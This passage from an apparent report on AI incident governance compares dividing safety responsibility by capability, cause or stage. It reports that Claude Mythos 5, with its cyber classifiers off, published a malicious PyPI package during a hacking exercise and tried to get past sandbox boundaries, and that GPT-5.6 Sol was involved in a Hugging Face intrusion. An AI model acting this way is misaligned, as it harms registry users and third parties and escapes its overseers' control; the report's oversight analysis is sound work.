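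| Accepting the remaining risk | The chief executive or a designated person, whom the board can overrule | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy | "The appropriate governance function" |

When a safeguard is missing, these gaps make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a team neglected the job or nobody was assigned it.

### Assigning a test intrusion by capability, cause or stage

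A company can assign responsibility by capability, such as by having one team handle everything related to hacking. OpenAI's research leaders are an example of this approach. A company can also divide responsibility by cause, with one team for criminal users and another for misaligned models. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team fits this approach. A third option is to divide responsibility by stage, with different people responsible for research, internal use and release, as in OpenAI's November safeguards.

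Claude Mythos 5's attack through PyPI, the public software registry, shows how much the choice matters. The model, running with its cyber classifiers switched off, published a malicious package there while trying to solve a hacking exercise on Irregular's systems.

A cyber team would receive the case immediately because it involves hacking. Its members would understand the attack quickly and know whom to warn. They would also learn something about Mythos 5's abilities, since it had got past the registry's defences. But they could easily miss the same fault in tasks that don't involve hacking. Mythos 5 also tried to get past sandbox boundaries in simulated coding and data tasks, and a team that tests only hacking would never see those attempts.

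An alignment team would be much more likely to find them and to ask what in the model's training had made it reckless. But it might not get the case in time, because somebody first has to decide that the model was at fault. Anthropic initially blamed its models' intrusions mainly on operational failures, and only a month later did it also attribute them to alignment issues. It kept studying the models during that month, but a company that divided cases strictly by cause might have left this one with the people repairing the network.

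Dividing responsibility by cause could also leave the test unprotected. A misuse team could reasonably agree to switch off the cyber classifiers for an exercise because it involves no malicious users, and an alignment team might not know that it then had to provide a replacement.

A team responsible for the testing stage would have had to deal with that before the exercise began. It would be responsible for the network, the prompt, the monitoring and the model's behaviour, whoever might cause the harm. It would be less able to handle what happens before and after the test. Before the test, Anthropic's trainers had left out tasks that might have taught Mythos 5 to accept failure. Some partners were using the model without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was still writing rules for them a month after it disclosed the intrusion. A testing team could do its own job well and still fail to tell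 the trainers or the partners what it had learned.

Testing and release can overlap. OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol when the company tested it in the exercise that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that made its release team responsible for the whole model could have left nobody responsible for the test. It would be better to assign responsibility for each use of a model, so that the testing team is responsible for every test, even after the model is released.

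Dividing responsibility by stage seems best for deciding who must have protections in place, because it doesn't require guessing who will cause the harm. Dividing it by cause is more useful after an incident, when a company has to choose between banning a customer and retraining a model. Knowing which capability was involved helps the company judge how much damage a repeat could do. A company can use all three, but one person then has to stay responsible for each incident until every team has accepted its part. OpenAI's paging rule brings the right teams together for the first half hour. After that, its governance framework leaves the investigation to unnamed "response teams".
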